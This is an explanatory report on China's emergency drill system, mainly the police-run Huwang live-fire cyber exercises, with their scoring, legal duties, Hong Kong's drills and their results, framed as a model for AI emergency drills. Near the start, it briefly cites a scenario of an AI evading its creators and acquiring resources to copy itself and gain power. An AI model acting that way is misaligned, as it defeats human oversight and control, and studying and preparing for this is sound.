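# China's national live-fire cyber defense exercises as a model for AI emergency drills

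## What kinds of emergency drill does China hold, and who runs them?

Huwang (护网, "Protect the Net") is a yearly exercise in which authorised hackers attack the working networks of Chinese government bodies and critical infrastructure while the networks' owners defend them. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police ministry, runs it and by most accounts has done so since 2016. Chinese security workers often shorten the name to HW or HVV. Huwang is part of a much larger system of emergency drills, in which officials also rehearse reactor accidents, earthquakes, subway derailments and computer failures, mostly without hackers. Different agencies run different kinds of drill.

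China has recently added AI to the same system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that Chinese authorities now regard AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics or natural disasters. They are concerned with two kinds of emergency, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by hacking infrastructure or building weapons. The system works as its user intends, so responders have to find the user and cut off access as well as repair the damage. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside its authorised scope in ways that the people responsible cannot stop or reverse in time. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI evades its creators and acquires resources on its own to copy itself and gain power.

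Nobody yet knows how well exercises designed for cyberattacks, floods and reactor accidents would prepare a government for either of these, and much depends on the form of the drill.

### Forms of drill

Drills differ in how much of the emergency is real. In a tabletop exercise, officials and companies talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without touching real systems. The organisers feed them injects, which are pieces of invented news or evidence that force a decision, such as a hospital reporting that its computers have locked or a foreign embassy asking whether the attack came from Chinese soil. A tabletop is cheap and can bring together people who would not otherwise meet. It shows whether they know who decides what, and exposes cases where two agencies each believe they hold the same power. It cannot test whether a backup will restore or whether anyone answers the duty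 phone at three in the morning, because participants assume that orders are carried out.

In a functional drill, staff actually carry out one or more tasks, such as opening a command centre, sending an alert or rebuilding a database, but the emergency is imaginary and field teams stay at their bases. Organisers can time the work and find faults in equipment and procedure, but they learn less about what happens when all the tasks need the same people at once.

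In a full-scale drill, people and vehicles go into the field. Firefighters deploy, residents leave their homes and hospitals receive pretend casualties. Only this kind of drill tests transport, supplies and radio contact together. It is also expensive, and organisers commonly script it in advance because moving thousands of people without notice is dangerous. A smooth performance therefore shows that the agencies can carry out the script, but not how well they would improvise.

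In a live-fire exercise, attackers carry out real attacks and defenders try to stop them, either on working systems or on a cyber range, a closed replica of real networks. The exercise needs a neutral referee who sets the rules, checks claimed attacks, awards points and can halt it. Its main advantage over a scripted drill is that the opponent thinks and adapts. Its weakness is that the attackers must stop short of serious damage, so it doesn't test how people would evacuate a district, ration electricity or explain a blackout to the public.

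Chinese officials usually distinguish only tabletop drills (桌面演练) from practical ones (实战演练, literally "actual combat drills"). The second term covers both a fire brigade's field exercise and a hacking contest, so a news report of an "actual combat" drill is not evidence that anyone played the enemy.

### Plans, phases and agencies

The system's legal basis is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the Emergency Response Law, whose revised text took effect on 1 November 2024. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and what Chinese law calls social security incidents, such as terrorism and riots. Article 2 divides emergency work into four phases, each with its own chapter.

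In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, local governments survey hazards, stock supplies, write plans and hold drills. In the warning phase, officials monitor the hazards and issue blue, yellow, orange or red alerts, with red the most serious. An orange or red alert allows them to put rescue teams on standby, move people out and close public places. Once an emergency occurs, the response phase gives them wider powers, including traffic control and the requisition of private equipment (Articles 73 and 76). The recovery phase covers repairs, compensation and an inquiry. Article 92 requires the government that led the response to establish the causes, draw lessons and report them to higher authorities. Zhang and colleagues trace this four-phase system to the early 2000s and note that Chinese standard-setters have already adopted the phases for AI incidents.

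Below the law, China has several levels of written emergency plans. The State Council's *突发事件应急预案管理办法* (2024), which governs how officials write and manage these plans, defines an emergency plan as a scheme that a government body, company or other organisation draws up in advance so that it can respond lawfully, quickly and in good order. The highest is the *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, the national overall emergency plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (the cabinet) issued in February 2025 to replace one from 2005. Next come special plans for particular hazards and departmental plans for single ministries, and every province, city and county writes its own set to match.

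Local plans in Sichuan province illustrate the layering. Rural Cangxi County's cybersecurity incident plan, *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2023), cites as its basis the national overall plan, the national cybersecurity plan, the provincial cybersecurity plan and the county's own overall plan. Guangyuan, the city that administers Cangxi, has a similar plan, *广元市网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2022), which lists drills under preventive work, next to training and public education.

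Who commands the response depends on the incident's severity, which has four grades. Under the national overall plan, counties handle "general" incidents and cities handle "relatively large" ones. The province normally takes charge of the top two grades, "major" and "especially major", and the central leadership can set up a national command when needed. A government that cannot cope passes the incident to a higher level. An exception relevant to AI covers extreme events of low probability and high risk, for which officials must raise the response level decisively without waiting for the damage to meet the usual threshold.

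Five bodies matter most for cyber and AI emergencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the 2025 plan also has it coordinate the response to incidents involving networks, data and information security. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, coordinates the response to major social security incidents. It also guides and supervises the protection of critical information infrastructure, under the CAC's overall coordination, according to Article 3 of the State Council's 2021 regulations (*关键信息基础设施安全保护条例*). This legal category covers networks whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or public welfare.

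A power company therefore deals with the police about protecting its control systems, and with the internet regulator's response system once a serious attack succeeds. The MPS sent its 2020 instructions on protecting critical networks to every central ministry and every centrally owned enterprise. DigiChina published an English version by the legal scholar Rogier Creemers as *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020).

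The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and factories. Under its *工业控制系统信息安全事件应急管理工作指南* (2017), a guide to security incidents in industrial control systems, MIIT can send a working group to an affected plant, and the firm must submit a written report within 30 days of restoring its systems. The Ministry of Emergency Management handles natural disasters and workplace accidents. It was created in a 2018 reorganisation and then took over coordinating the country's emergency plans, according to its *文字解读《突发事件应急预案管理办法》* (2024). It can call on a national fire and rescue service as its main force, supported by specialist teams, the army and volunteers, according to the State Council's *“十四五”国家应急体系规划* (2021), the five-year plan for the emergency system.

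CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, is a technical centre with no command authority. It is useful because it can track an outbreak as it spreads. During the worldwide ransomware attack of May 2017, it had counted more than a million attacks and almost 10,000 infected machines in China by midday on 13 May, and about 35,000 infected machines the next day, a CNCERT official said in *让互联网装上“安全网* (2017), from the state broadcaster CCTV.

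The 2025 plan includes AI safety in a long list of things officials must monitor, alongside epidemics and financial anomalies, but does not itself assign AI incidents to a lead agency.

### Legal duties to hold drills

The Cybersecurity Law is the main source of drill duties for computer networks. China's legislature passed it in 2016 and amended it in October 2025, and the amended text came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment moved the drill duties from Articles 34 and 39 of the original law, which appears in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), to Articles 36 and 41. Article numbers below follow the translation of the amended law by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

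| Who must hold drills | Rule | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 36(d); 2021 regulations, Art. 15(3) | "Regularly" |
| Departments in charge of each critical sector, such as energy or finance | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 55; 2021 regulations, Art. 25 | "Regularly" |
| CAC, together with other departments | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 41(b) and 55 | "Regularly" |
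| Provinces and central ministries, for cybersecurity incidents | National cybersecurity incident plan of 2017 | At least once a year |
| MIIT, local industry authorities and industrial firms | MIIT guide, Art. 21 | "Regularly" |
| National command bodies and the departments that draft national plans | National overall plan, section 5.3 | "Regularly" |
| Bodies responsible for special and departmental plans | 2024 measures on emergency plans | At least once every three years |
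| County and township governments; schools | Emergency Response Law, Arts. 42 and 43 | No interval |

The requirement to hold drills "regularly" is less exact than the rule on security tests. Article 40 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges the operators of critical networks to test the security of their systems at least once a year, and Article 17 of the 2021 regulations repeats the interval. An operator that skips the annual test has plainly broken the law, but one that last held a drill two years ago can argue that it has complied. Only the 2017 plan requires yearly cybersecurity drills, and it applies to provinces and ministries, which report the results to the CAC.

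The penalties for failing to drill are modest. Under Article 61 of the amended law, a critical infrastructure operator that neglects this duty is ordered to correct the failure and may be fined 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000). The fine can reach a million yuan if the operator refuses to comply or if harm follows, and more if the consequences are severe. The national overall plan also provides for holding officials to account if they fail to organise drills regularly.

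Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the 2021 regulations specify what form a drill must take, so a tabletop exercise would satisfy both. Article 31 of the regulations prohibits probing critical networks for weaknesses without approval from the CAC or the MPS, or authorisation from the sector's supervising department or the operator. The annual cyber exercise, which attacks working systems, would therefore be illegal without such permission, and its legal basis is separate from the ordinary duty to rehearse an emergency plan.

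Article 28 of the Emergency Response Law requires the body that wrote a plan to revise it when a drill exposes problems. The published rules give outsiders no way to check whether this happens.

### Nuclear, disaster and cyber-plan drills

China's national nuclear exercises are code-named Shendun (神盾, "Divine Shield"). The first, in November 2009, simulated an accident at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in Jiangsu province, and another followed in June 2015. A nuclear exercise rehearses how people who do not normally work together would respond to an accident. While the plant's operators try to cool the core, others measure radiation downwind, and the provincial government decides whether residents should shelter, take iodine tablets or leave. The reactor keeps running safely throughout, and participants respond to simulated readings and reports.

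The Ministry of Emergency Management runs its own series of full-scale field drills, Emergency Mission (应急使命), with real rescue teams. In May 2021 it rehearsed the response to a major earthquake at Ya'an, in the mountains of Sichuan. In 2022 it rehearsed an earthquake rescue at high altitude and in the cold at Zhangye, in Gansu province. The drills mainly test whether fire crews, soldiers, medical teams and supply convoys from different places can work under one command.

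Public accounts of both series come largely from the organisers and state media, which report the scenario and turnout but seldom the mistakes, so claims about results also call for caution. *筑牢安全防线 守护万家灯火*, a May 2026 newspaper report on disaster preparedness by Liu and Wang, uses as its main example the response to the magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Dingri in Tibet on 7 January 2025. According to the report, rescue aircraft were overhead within 10 minutes, and soldiers and firefighters were digging within half an hour. Within a day, communications, roads and power were coming back and most survivors had tents. If those times are right, the response was very fast, but they do not show how much of the speed came from drills, since forces already stationed nearby and generous central funding would also have helped.

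More routine drills get less publicity, but their rules are often easier to examine. In July 2024 the Ministry of Transport's *城市轨道交通运营突发事件应急演练管理办法* (2024) set out how cities must rehearse emergencies on their metro systems. It covers collisions, derailments, equipment failures and sudden passenger surges, and it puts the city's transport authority in charge of supervision. Where a line runs between two cities, their authorities must set up a joint mechanism for drills. An AI emergency could require similar coordination on a larger scale, because the computers, the company and the victims may all be in different jurisdictions.

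The drills most similar to the annual cyber exercise are those held under the national cybersecurity incident plan. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) reported that the Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs, the CAC's Communist Party name, released the plan on 27 June 2017, with six categories of incident and four levels of warning and response. According to Reuters (2017), the warnings use the same four colours as those for floods and storms, and departments must open international channels of communication when a security threat suddenly crosses borders. A province that rehearses this plan practises grading an incident, notifying Beijing, warning the public and asking for technical help, none of which requires an attacker to take part. The provinces report to the CAC and not to the public, so outsiders can say little about how demanding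 these drills are.

All of these drills practice abilities that an attack-defense contest does not, such as warning the public. Under the national overall plan, local officials are to beat gongs, blow whistles and knock on doors to reach people whom a phone alert will miss, including the elderly, remote villages and anyone asleep at night. The plan's normal limit for holding the first press conference after a serious incident is 24 hours. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a city's hospitals or water supply would call for such warnings and press conferences, along with an evacuation plan and weeks of repair.

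The largest gap is in rehearsing decisions made at the top of government. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to order or approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular region when national security or public order requires them. Such an order might contain a fast-spreading attack, but it would also interrupt payments, hospital records and messages between emergency crews. Defenders in a live-fire exercise can disconnect a server and lose some points, but rehearsing the disconnection of a province requires the ministries that would have to order it and those that would have to deal with the effects.

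## How do the annual police-run cyber exercises work?

The national round of Huwang lasts a few weeks each summer, and provinces, cities and industries hold shorter rounds. The MPS publishes little about any of them. Its documents confirm that the exercises are annual and that organisations must cooperate, but most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from participants and from companies that earn money from the exercises. Hong Kong, which held its first drill of this kind in 2024, is more open.

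### Growth since 2016

The exercises are usually dated to 2016, based on the security industry's recollections. QiAnXin (2021), one of China's largest cybersecurity vendors, announced in its company magazine that the 2021 exercise was opening and looked back on how such exercises had changed over "five years". Counting back five years from 2021 gives 2016, but if 2021 was the fifth annual round, the first was in 2017. The phrase therefore supports the usual date but doesn't settle it.

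The MPS's instructions of July 2020 do not settle it either. They neither use the name Huwang nor mention a first round, but they do show that police exercises were an annual event by 2020. They require ministries and network operators to cooperate with the inspections, contests and exercises that the police organise every year. (The English version in DigiChina says "coordinate with", but the Chinese verb, 配合, means to cooperate with someone who is in charge.)

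QiAnXin described growth over those five years in general terms, saying the exercises had become larger, their rules more mature and their schedule regular. The company sells protection to the organisations under attack, so it had reason to stress the exercises' importance. Other evidence supports its account, at least on the spread to local governments. A note to investors from the brokerage Guolian Securities (2019), dated 5 December, listed recent live-fire exercises in the island province of Hainan, the provincial capital Hefei, the port of Qinhuangdao and Heihe, a small city on the Russian border. The electricity industry was also running its own exercises. The analysts expected "Protect the Net" and new technical standards, in effect since 1 December, to raise sales of security products.

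Individual cities have also held large exercises. Shanghai's "Panshi Action" (磐石, "bedrock") involved 30 attack and defense teams and 123 telecommunications, internet, connected-vehicle and industrial companies, according to DeWu Technology's post *What Shanghai's "Panshi Action" Cyber Drill Reveals About Industry Security*. DeWu, which runs the shopping app Poizon, took part as a defender, and its post survives in a condensed version on another website. The post dates the closing meeting to March 2022, but it cites a national "Digital China" plan that China's leadership published in February 2023, so the meeting probably took place in March 2023.

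Botcrawl's *Chinese Cyber Attack Training Exposes Government Network Weaknesses and Red Team Tactics* reports that more than 46 government exercises took place across China in 2025. Botcrawl, a cybersecurity news site, took the figure from slides that circulated on a Chinese hacker forum late that year. Their author, who uses the alias Rj45mp and appears to be a security worker from Shenzhen, had presented them at a conference in Changsha. The figure relies on this one pseudonymous source, and Botcrawl cites no official count to support it.

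The figure is still plausible. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, so one exercise in each plus the national round would make 32, and city exercises or second rounds could easily account for the rest. According to the slides, September is the busiest month. If the figure covers only exercises on government systems, exercises at banks, power companies and other industries would add to the total.

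Control of the exercises also changed as they spread. The slides list three central institutions in the government exercises: the police, the CAC as coordinator and supervisor, and the government data bureaus, which are both defenders and targets. In Shanghai, the lead organiser was the city's Communications Administration, which answers to the industry ministry MIIT, and the police were one of several partners. The national round is therefore police-run, but the local and industrial ones are only partly so.

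### Two activities called "Protect the Net"

The name Huwang is confusing because the MPS also uses it for a broader programme of police work. *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* (Talbert, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes an annual meeting on "Clean Net/Protect the Net" (净网/护网). At the 2025 meeting, the ministry told police forces to strengthen protection of critical infrastructure and security testing of important systems. Talbert treats this programme as the framework for the live-fire exercises, but says in a note that the link comes from cybersecurity industry reports.

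The MPS's 2020 instructions list supervision and inspections separately from contests and exercises among the activities that the police organise every year. In an inspection, officers check whether an organisation follows the rules and can summon its managers or impose penalties, whereas in an exercise, attackers try to get in and defenders who fail lose points. A news item about a county police force carrying out "Protect the Net" may therefore describe visits to offices and warnings to companies, with no attackers involved. After an exercise, however, the police can use their enforcement powers against an organisation that leaves its flaws unrepaired.

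### Hong Kong's published drills

The Hong Kong drills give the clearest official picture of a Chinese live-fire exercise on working systems. They are separate from the MPS exercise. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and its Digital Policy Office leads the drills with the Hong Kong police's cybercrime bureau and several technical bodies. But the organisers borrowed heavily from the mainland, inviting security firms with long experience of such exercises to advise them.

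| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15–17 November | 10–12 October |
| Length | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Defending teams | 12 (nine government departments, three public organisations) | 34 (25 government departments, nine public organisations) |
| Attacking teams | 5 | 15 |
| Mainland firms advising | 8 | 15 |
| Observers | More than 400 people | More than 250 people |

The attackers in the first drill were mostly local. Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong Cybersecurity Attack and Defence Drill 2024 launched today* (2024) lists attackers from a research institute, two colleges and the two winning teams of an earlier hacking tournament. Mainland involvement grew in the second year. Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong Cybersecurity Attack and Defence Drill 2025 launched today* (2025) mentions mainland practitioners among the attackers and three leading teams recommended by the Cyberspace Administration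 of neighbouring Guangdong province. The government timed that drill to test its systems before the National Games in November and the Legislative Council election in December.

In Hong Kong's 2024 drill, the attackers would stay in an operations room in Tsing Yi, one of the city's islands, for all 60 hours, Chen wrote in the South China Morning Post report *Hong Kong launches first cybersecurity drill after surge in hacking cases*. The defenders stayed in their own offices and kept up their normal work. The targets were 16 government systems, and attackers were allowed to deceive staff with fake emails as well as probe the machines.

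Confining the attackers to one room has practical advantages, although the press releases mention only a "strictly controlled environment". Organisers know who is attacking at every moment, can watch them work and can stop them all at once. If all the attack traffic leaves through known connections, organisers can also distinguish it from the traffic of real criminals.

The organisers tripled the number of attacking teams in 2025, but the attacking time per defender hardly changed because the number of defenders also nearly tripled. It rose from 25 team-hours (five teams working for 60 hours against 12 defenders) to about 26 (15 teams working for 60 hours against 34 defenders). The expansion included more organisations but did not make the test harder for each one, unless the attackers were more skilled. Mainland rounds probably strain defenders for much longer, since the national round is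 most commonly reported to last two to three weeks, six to eight times as long as 60 hours.

The Hong Kong government reported that all systems and services ran normally throughout the 2024 and 2025 drills. According to Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong Cybersecurity Attack and Defence Drill 2024 successfully concludes* (2024), judging panels took part in the 2024 drill, and the departments responsible for each system would receive the findings. Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong Cybersecurity Attack and Defence Drill 2025 successfully concludes* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the next year. Staff from organisations that had not yet taken part could tour the 2024 drill to prepare for a later one, and the organisers promised to share its lessons at a symposium that December.

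The Hong Kong government has published when hackers attacked the city's public services in its drill, how many teams they formed and who invited them, and it says that nothing broke. Participants' accounts of the mainland's national exercise disagree even on its length. Hong Kong's press releases, however, give no scores, no number of successful break-ins and no list of the systems under attack, so they show that the drill was orderly but not how well the departments defended themselves.

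### Preparing for a round

The national round normally starts in July or August, though Talbert notes that the timing sometimes shifts with geopolitical events. In June 2026, Talbert expected that year's activities to begin in the summer. The most detailed public description of the calendar, pay and scoring is *What Is China's "Huwang" Cybersecurity Exercise*, a post by the training school MaGe Linux Operations that now circulates in condensed form. The school wrote it for potential recruits before the 2023 round and offered its graduates referrals for jobs in the exercise. Because the school had a motive to make the work look important and lucrative, the post's figures are best read as a recruiter's claims.

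According to MaGe, the national round lasts two to three weeks, a provincial round about two weeks and an industry round about one week. Elsewhere the same post gives the attackers a month. It does not explain the difference, but the two figures may refer to different years or include different amounts of preparation. Each province sets its own dates.

Defenders therefore know roughly when to expect an attack, but not what route it will take. They may spend months preparing. The MPS's 2020 instructions tell operators to inventory their equipment, reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, and staff command centres around the clock. They also tell organisations to fund drills and contests from their existing budgets. These duties also apply outside the exercises, but an exercise shows whether organisations have fulfilled them.

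Much of this work goes to contractors. Talbert found an April 2024 procurement document in which Guangdong Power Grid, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Southern Power Grid, set aside about $175,000 for technical support to improve its attack and defense skills. The money was part of a $6.5 million budget for cybersecurity services. In 2023 State Grid, the other large grid operator, bought support for attackers from one of its own subsidiaries and support for defenders from another.

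Smaller organisations may hire temporary staff for the exercise. MaGe quotes pay of 1,500 to 3,000 yuan a day (roughly $200 to $450). At those rates, staffing one post in three shifts for 15 days would cost 67,500 to 135,000 yuan before any agency fee. That is about as much as the basic fine for a critical infrastructure operator that fails to hold required drills.

How the police choose defenders is unclear. According to MaGe, they select units at random. QiAnXin, in a 2025 article that Talbert cites, called the exercises routine for its government and corporate clients, "especially" those with critical infrastructure. Both could be true if the police choose at random from a list made up largely of such organisations. The MPS does have a list, compiled under 2020 instructions that require the departments in charge of telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services,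 e-government and the defense industry to identify the critical networks in their fields and report them to the ministry.

In Hong Kong, attackers are allowed to attack only each participant's "designated" systems. This is safer, but a designated system may be easier to defend than the forgotten server next to it. The slides that Botcrawl describes suggest mainland organisers let attackers range more widely. The slides list scoring targets that include retired systems and badly isolated test environments, which organisations would be unlikely to nominate.

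The attackers are mostly professionals. MaGe mentions penetration testers from security vendors (people who break into clients' systems by agreement to find weaknesses) and national cybersecurity experts. The pool of attackers is large. In their 2025 conference talk *Simulation Meets Reality*, Danowski and Benincasa drew on company directories, job advertisements and other Chinese-language sources to identify 120 Chinese companies that provide attack-defense exercises or cyber ranges. The same companies and exercises help to train hackers for the state.

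Infrastructure companies also supply attackers for the exercises. China Southern Power Grid sends its own attack and defense specialists to national exercises, according to state media reports that Talbert cites. Staff of the two grid operators have also won prizes in contests such as the Wangding Cup, the MPS's main hacking competition. These contests help the police find recruits, and under the 2020 instructions, organisations are supposed to use competitions to find talented people and record them in databases.

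Team colours vary between Chinese accounts of the exercises. Western organisers call attackers the red team and defenders the blue team. Chinese agencies and large companies usually reverse the colours, as the army does at its Zhurihe training base, where a "blue force" plays the foreign enemy. But many Chinese security workers use the Western colours, as do MaGe and the Hong Kong government, so a prize for the best "red team" can go to either attackers or defenders.

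### The attack phase

According to DeWu's account of the Shanghai exercise, the organisers first refined the adjudication rules, then chose the teams, defined the targets and built the environments for the scenarios before starting the live attacks. The rules have to come first because the attackers need legal permission, and a hacker who strays from the agreed targets may be committing a crime.

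According to MaGe, attackers may use any method to enter a defender's network, where they leave a marker. The marker proves that they reached a system and could have done harm there, so they don't need to cause real damage, such as deleting a database.

"Any method" is probably an exaggeration. Organisers have to forbid acts such as overloading a hospital's servers, altering bank records or releasing software that copies itself from one company to the next. The drills in Hong Kong could hardly have kept every service running without such limits. Neither MaGe's post nor the MPS's 2020 instructions list forbidden acts for the mainland exercise, so its exact limits are uncertain.

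Organisers also need a record of what the authorised attackers do. In Hong Kong the single operations room makes this easy. The mainland's scoring rules, as MaGe describes them, reward defenders who discover real hackers during the exercise, and this would be unworkable without a similar record. If a bank finds an intruder in its payroll system and claims the reward, the referee can rule out the exercise's own teams only by matching the bank's evidence against a log of their addresses, times and targets. The simplest way to keep such a log is to make all attackers work through one monitored platform.

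Defenders also have to produce evidence. They monitor their systems 24 hours a day, MaGe reports, and since 2021 their score has depended on whether they detect an attack, respond to it and recover. When they notice an intrusion, they must therefore be able to show when it began, which machines it affected, how staff removed the intruder and whether the system is working again. The attackers submit their own proof of entry. If their log shows entry at 9 a.m. and the defender reports it at noon, the detection time is three hours. If the defender reports nothing, the attackers' marker is proof of an undetected intrusion.

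Referees have discretion, for example in deciding whether a marker on a shared cloud server counts against the city that runs it or the hospital that uses it. Shanghai's organisers treated adjudication as skilled work, giving an award to the best adjudicating unit as well as to the best attackers and defenders. MaGe's description of the national round does not cover who the referees are or whether a defender can appeal.

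### Scoring

Attackers earn points for each success, and the number depends on the target. The slides described by Botcrawl sort targets in government exercises into three tiers based on how important they are, how sensitive their data are and how much damage a break-in could do.

- **High:** cloud management platforms, systems that control who may log in, population databases, healthcare systems and central platforms for public services.
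- **Medium:** the systems behind government mobile apps, official social media accounts, financial administration tools and internal collaboration software.
- **Low:** public web portals, retired systems and badly isolated test environments.

The tiers steer attackers away from easy targets and towards those that would matter in a real attack. Without them, a team could win by breaking into hundreds of neglected websites. The tiers also push attackers towards shared systems, because breaking into a platform that serves 50 departments is worth much more than entering one department's website.

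According to MaGe, defenders start with 10,000 points and lose some with each breach. The school reports that since a rule change in 2021, defenders can limit their losses by detecting, responding to and recovering from an attack, and can gain extra points only by finding real hackers. This suggests that they could previously earn extra points in other ways, which the post does not specify. QiAnXin's magazine that year described defenders as moving from passing compliance checks towards running security operations all year, which fits the reported change but does not confirm the scoring.

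A small example shows the effect of the change. The starting score of 10,000 comes from MaGe and the tiers come from Botcrawl. The other numbers are invented, as are the assumptions that attackers gain what an unaware defender loses and that a complete response halves the loss.

| System in an imaginary city health bureau | Tier | Attackers gain | Defender loses if it does not notice | Defender loses if it detects, removes and repairs |
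|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten test server | Low | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| System behind a clinic-booking app | Medium | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Patient records database | High | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Bureau A has strong outer defenses. It keeps the attackers out of the test server and the booking app, but they reach the patient records by another route and nobody notices. Bureau B lets the attackers into all three systems, finds them each time, removes them and restores the service.

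Under a simple deduction for each breach, A loses 3,000 points and finishes with 7,000, while B loses 4,000 and finishes with 6,000. A wins, although it still hasn't detected an intruder in its patient records. Under the newer rule, A still finishes with 7,000, but B loses only 2,000 and finishes with 8,000. If B also found a real criminal during the exercise, an invented bonus of 500 points would bring it to 8,500.

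The attackers score the same under both rules because the response affects only the defender's deductions. They gain 3,000 points from A and 4,000 from B, so they may still prefer to attack B.

The newer rule suits a defender's job better, because determined attackers usually get in somewhere and the harm depends heavily on how long they stay. It also gives defenders a reason to report an intrusion they might otherwise conceal, since in the example the penalty for silence is twice the penalty after a good report. The strength of this incentive depends on the actual size of the reduction for reporting, which MaGe does not give. The Shanghai organisers' work on their own adjudication rules suggests that local exercises may use different numbers.

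### Rankings and repairs

The organisers rank the teams at the end. At Shanghai's closing meeting, they awarded first, second and third prizes and recognised outstanding attackers and defenders, the most improved unit and notable results. DeWu publicised its award as an outstanding defender, which suggests that companies value the prizes as advertising. Hong Kong does not name winners in its press releases.

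On the mainland, a poor result can have consequences beyond the ranking. The MPS's 2020 instructions require operators of critical networks to promptly correct the weaknesses that drills expose. If an operator leaves a serious flaw unfixed for a long time, the police can place the case under special supervision, summon the responsible managers jointly with the department in charge of the sector, and impose penalties. After a major incident, that department must organise repairs throughout the sector.

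Local leaders have reason to care about the exercises because every year the police assess each locality's cybersecurity as part of a wider evaluation of how well it maintains public order. The police also select model organisations, report the results to the Party committee and the government, and notify the internet regulator. The instructions do not specify how much an exercise score counts in the assessment.

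Hong Kong's government sends each participating department the report on its own systems for "reference and follow-up". It has not published a deadline for repairs or any later check on whether departments made them.

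## What have the cyber exercises achieved, and what do they distort?

The annual cyber exercise has pushed Chinese organisations to find and repair weaknesses that paper inspections missed. It is much harder to tell how much safer they have become, because the MPS does not appear to publish how many flaws the attackers find, how many of those flaws organisations repair, or how quickly defenders notice an attack. Most of the available figures come from security vendors. The exercises also encourage some behaviour that protects scores but not networks, and they produce skills and knowledge that Chinese state hackers can use abroad.

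### Finding what inspections miss

An organisation can pass an equipment check with a firewall that stops no attackers. A firewall controls which traffic may pass between two networks, but QiAnXin reported in the March 2021 issue of its magazine that some organisations had set theirs to let any machine reach any other, because stricter rules got in the way of their work. Others had bought monitoring tools that produced more than a thousand alerts a second, too many for staff to pick out a real attack.

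One story in the same issue, which QiAnXin says it based on a real case, is about a manufacturer of specialised equipment that had just bought a full set of security products in late 2020. Its head hired QiAnXin's attack team to spend two weeks testing them. At first, the company's web filter caught the attackers' malicious files, and a recruiter passed their booby-trapped CV to the security department. The attackers then posed as an angry customer with a cracked robot arm and argued with a customer service worker for half an hour, until she opened a compressed file.

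Her computer held unencrypted passwords for the office system. From there the attackers identified the staff who ran the factory's control systems, guessed two weak passwords and found a flaw in the software that separated the factory network from the office network. They could then have stopped and restarted production machinery. The story is partly an advertisement, since it ends with the lead attacker offering the client a QiAnXin security design. But the steps are common, and a document check would not have revealed that a worker would give in under pressure.

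That manufacturer volunteered, but the police exercises also reach organisations that would not. Organisations that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay away, so compulsory exercises give a truer picture than voluntary ones. They also put pressure on the weakest participants.

Repeating the exercise every year makes attackers and defenders adapt to each other. QiAnXin's history of the exercises, which dates the first one to 2016, describes this process. In 2016, direct attacks from the internet usually worked, and attackers who got through the outer layer could often move around inside easily. By 2018 defenders had become much better at noticing intrusions, so attackers turned to quieter methods, such as fake Wi-Fi networks, impersonation and break-ins through suppliers. By 2020 the older methods were becoming less effective, and attackers were searching for unknown flaws in office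 software and even in security products.

If this account is accurate, it is the best available evidence that the exercises improve defenses, because attackers with an easy route have no reason to spend weeks on a difficult one. But QiAnXin gives no success rates, and the improvement it describes is in organisations that had already taken part. An organisation facing its first round in 2020 may have been as exposed as the first participants were in 2016.

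Rankings give managers a reason to pay for better defenses. QiAnXin (2022) advertised how its monitoring service helped a mother-and-baby brand climb into its city's top five. Results also circulate privately. In September 2023 Peking University met with the cybersecurity contacts of all its units to discuss the results of its own drills and the Education Ministry's, along with recent ransomware and phishing incidents. Nie Jun, who ran QiAnXin's network security department, advised security managers to use exercise victories to get larger budgets. Guangdong Power Grid's contracts show that some large operators spend money on attack and defense skills, but nobody has published a national total.

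Exercises may also catch real hackers. QiAnXin reports that during a central ministry's exercise in 2020, defenders traced an intrusion to OceanLotus, a hacking group that Western security companies link to Vietnam. The company made the claim in an advertisement for the monitoring product the defenders used, so it deserves some caution. But it is plausible, because an organisation that watches its network day and night for several weeks will notice things it would otherwise miss.

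### The published figures

The few public figures are mostly about flaws. QiAnXin found that weaknesses inside organisations' own networks were the largest category of problems exposed in the 2020 exercises, at 47%. Most were flaws that staff had failed to patch, some of which had been public for years. NSFOCUS (2023), another Chinese security vendor, confirmed hundreds of flaws that attackers had used in exercises in the first half of 2023. Office software and devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, accounted for 56% of them. Known flaws still outnumbered unknown ones, though unknown ones had become more common.

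The largest single figure comes from the power industry, where State Grid's attackers and defenders found 1,323 flaws between January and May 2018, according to a Chinese industry article that Talbert cites. The figure covers their work in general rather than one exercise, and Talbert does not report how serious the flaws were or how many the company repaired.

The hundreds of flaws found in six months show that the exercises uncover real problems. But if attackers were still getting in through well-known flaws in 2023, seven years after the first round, many organisations were not keeping up with repairs. QiAnXin's editors similarly complained in 2021 that weaknesses exposed in successive exercises still needed improvement, including unknown equipment connected to the internet, poorly controlled suppliers and staff who fell for deception. However, each year brings new participants and new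 software, so a total that stays high does not prove that the same organisations keep making the same mistakes.

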